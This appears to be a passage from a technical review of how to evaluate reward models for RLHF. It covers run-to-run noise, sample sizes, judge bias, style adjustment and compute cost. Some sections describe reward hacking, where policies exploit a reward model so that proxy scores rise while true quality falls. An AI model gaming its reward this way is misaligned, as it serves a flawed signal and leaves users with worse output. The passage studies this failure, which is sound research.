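Repeating a run with a different random seed shows how much results vary by chance. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models with the same recipe, and the resulting policies scored 0.8 points apart. If these count as repeats, they suggest a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs, although two runs give only a crude estimate. This estimate is larger than the standard deviation of 0.4 points among the policies from all nine of their similarly good reward models.

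More evaluation data can't replace repeated training. Raychev and colleagues calculated intervals by resampling the gold judge's comparisons, and the intervals for five of the eight gaps between verdict-only and Thinking judges were clearly above zero. But they trained only one policy for each combination of judge and policy size, so the intervals don't show whether a second run would give the same result.

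Noise between runs also hides real relationships. If $\rho$ is the true correlation between a cheap measurement and policy quality, the expected correlation is roughly

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_n^2/k}}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of true quality between policies, $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise between runs, and $k$ is the number of seeds per reward model. If the two standard deviations are equal, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.57 with one seed and 0.69 with three.

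### How many reward models are enough?

About 30 reward models are enough to tell a strong predictor from a mediocre one. Suppose a measurement truly correlates at 0.8 with the results, and the team wants an 80% chance of ruling out a correlation of 0.5 at the 5% significance level. On Fisher's scale, used earlier for the Chatbot Arena result, the required number is

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.8) - \operatorname{artanh}(0.5)}\right)^2 = 3 + \left(\frac{2.80}{0.549}\right)^2 \approx 29$$

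and rounding up leaves a small margin. Ruling out a correlation of zero would take only 10 reward models, but ruling out 0.7 would take about 150.

These numbers assume no training noise. If noise varies as much as true quality does, telling a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.5 takes about 110 reward models with one seed each, or 55 with three seeds each, which is 165 runs. Adding a new reward model therefore helps more in estimating a correlation than repeating an old one, but the team still needs some repeats to measure the noise.

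The number of reward models needed is different when comparing two low-compute measurements on the same models, because both are checked against the same training results. If their true correlations with those results are 0.8 and 0.5, about 26 reward models are enough when the measurements correlate at 0.7 with each other, and about 45 when they correlate at 0.4. Both figures again ignore training noise.

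### What should count as a better policy?

Votes from the intended users are the most direct evidence, but they are slow to collect. Distinguishing a 55% preference for one policy from an even split takes about 780 votes on that pair, with the same 80% power. In Frick and colleagues' Arena experiment, each pair of policies got about 190 votes. They could still separate some of the policies because the Bradley-Terry model combines votes from all the pairs. Giving each of thirty policies as many votes as each of theirs received would take about 30,000 votes in total.

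Tasks with checkable answers take little effort to evaluate, and their scores don't depend on taste. However, they provide little evidence about advice or conversation, where developers most need a learned reward model. A language-model judge can evaluate advice and conversation, and a gold reward model can score every checkpoint, but both make mistakes that the reward model being tested may share.

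Shared mistakes inflate the measured gain. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality $r^*$ plus an error $e$, and the judge's score is $r^*$ plus an error $e_J$, with both errors independent of quality. For a small amount of optimisation with penalty strength $\beta$,

$$\text{measured gain} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Cov}(e, e_J)\big], \qquad \text{true gain} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}(r^*)$$

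If quality, the reward model's error and the judge's error each have a variance of 1, and the two errors correlate at 0.5, the judge overstates the gain in quality by 50%. A reward model with errors just as large but uncorrelated with the judge's would produce an equally good policy but get a lower score.

Raychev and colleagues' results may contain this kind of bias, since their gold judge gave only verdicts, like the judges that did best. Its ratings imply that the best policy trained with a verdict-only judge should beat its counterpart trained with a Thinking judge in about 69% of comparisons when the training judges have 4 billion parameters, and 82% when they have 14 billion. When a different, much larger Qwen3 model compared 40 pairs of stories in each setting, the figures were 43% and 63%. Both are significantly lower than the ratings imply, so the size of the advantage depends heavily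 on the judge doing the comparison. This check wasn't fully independent, because both evaluating judges were Qwen3 models that gave only verdicts.

Shang and colleagues evaluated their policies with a gold reward model and with win rates from a GPT judge. Whatever the main standard, a team can repeat part of the evaluation with a judge from another model family. It can also recalculate the correlations after excluding any reward models that share the main judge's base model or training data.

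### Length, style and sameness

A policy can win votes by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. One way to adjust for this is to add the style difference to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma\,\Delta_{ij}\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of policy $i$, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $\gamma$ is the fitted effect of length on the vote. The formula can include formatting in the same way.

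Adjusting for style can change which training recipe looks better. When Wang and colleagues added the limit on extreme rewards to their 7-billion-parameter runs, the ArenaHard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-adjusted score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. Changes this small could be noise. Both scores are worth reporting, because some questions deserve longer answers and the adjustment can discount real quality.

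Neither score measures whether a policy repeats itself across answers. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated verdict-only checkpoint began with the same line. A judge who sees one story from each policy at a time cannot notice this, because finding it requires comparing a policy's answers with one another.

### Costs and cheaper stand-ins

Malik and colleagues report that each of their 17 PPO runs took two days on 16 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. That is 768 GPU-hours per run and about 13,000 in total. If the 8-minute run of RewardBench 2 needs one GPU, a PPO run uses nearly 6,000 times as many GPU-hours. Thirty PPO runs would take about 23,000 GPU-hours, or about $46,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, before any tuning, repeats or human votes.

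Smaller policies take less compute to train, but the reward model that works best for them may not work best for larger policies. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of four sizes with the same two 4-billion-parameter judges.

| Policy size | Lead of verdict-only over Thinking judge, in Elo points (95% interval) | When the policy trained with the Thinking judge peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −35 (−134 to 49) | Near the end |
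| 1.7 billion | 113 (43 to 176) | Near the end |
| 4 billion | 135 (49 to 241) | About step 320 |
| 8 billion | 302 (158 to 573) | About step 130 |

A developer who tested only the smallest policy would have slightly preferred the Thinking judge, which was much worse for the largest one. Short runs can also mislead. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the Thinking judge peaked after about 130 of 460 steps, so a developer who stopped there would have missed the decline that followed. Short runs are better for measuring how quickly a policy learns from a reward model than for finding out whether the policy will eventually exploit it.

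Best-of-N needs no training. Frick and colleagues argue that choosing among 32 answers moves the output about as far from the initial policy as PPO does. By the usual formula, best-of-32 has a KL divergence of 2.5, and a developer can check whether the planned training run stays that close. If the run goes much further, best-of-N doesn't test the reward model on the answers that matter most. Even at the same KL divergence, PPO may change the answers differently.

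Training with DPO takes less compute and still produces a policy, because all the reward models can score the same batch of answers, as in the Arena experiment. But nobody has established that reward models would rank the same under PPO as they do under DPO.

### Was it the reward model or the optimiser?

The main objection to end-to-end comparisons is that it's hard to tell why a policy turned out badly. The reward model may have scored answers badly, or the optimiser may have failed to learn from good scores. For example, the poor PPO results of Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models still have several possible explanations. A good result may also depend on the particular policy and algorithm.

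Training curves can narrow down the cause. If the proxy reward never rises, the optimiser isn't making progress, perhaps because the score gaps are too small. If the proxy reward rises while quality falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model. This happened with Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the gold judge fell sharply. Lai and colleagues saw the same pattern with RRM-32B.

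Even then, the reward model isn't always the only cause. Wang and colleagues' stabilising measures delayed the collapse without changing the reward model, so the failure came from the combination of the reward model and the training recipe.

Training one policy directly on the gold reward is a useful control. If it doesn't improve either, the problem is probably in the training set-up. This works only when the gold reward is a model or a program, because human voters can't score every answer during training.

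The best reply to the objection is to combine several reward models with several policies and algorithms. For two factors, the result $y_{ij}$ of training policy $j$ with reward model $i$ can be written as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + R_i + P_j + I_{ij} + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $R_i$ is the reward model's general effect, $P_j$ is the policy's, and $I_{ij}$ is the interaction, the part specific to that combination. If the interactions are small, one ranking works for all the policies. In the table above they are large, because the verdict-only judge's lead changes by 337 points between the smallest and largest policies. Separating an interaction from noise requires repeated seeds, which Shang and colleagues' experiment with 13 reward models included.

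Static tests are still useful for finding the cause of a bad result, especially with answers from the policy in question. Shang and colleagues' theory suggests which errors to look for. A wrong score below the policy's initial average usually does no harm unless the answer is among the best available, because training makes low-scoring answers less likely anyway. The versions of accuracy they developed to account for the harm of each error typically correlated better with training results than plain accuracy did, although some correlations were still weak.

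Testing 30 reward models with every combination of three policies and two algorithms would take 180 runs, or about 138,000 GPU-hours at Malik and colleagues' rate. A smaller design trains all 30 with one standard policy and algorithm, then tests eight of them in the other five combinations. Adding two extra seeds for five of the reward models brings the total to 80 runs, or about 61,000 GPU-hours. Malik and colleagues used 55,000 GPU-hours for their whole project, including training about 125 reward models.
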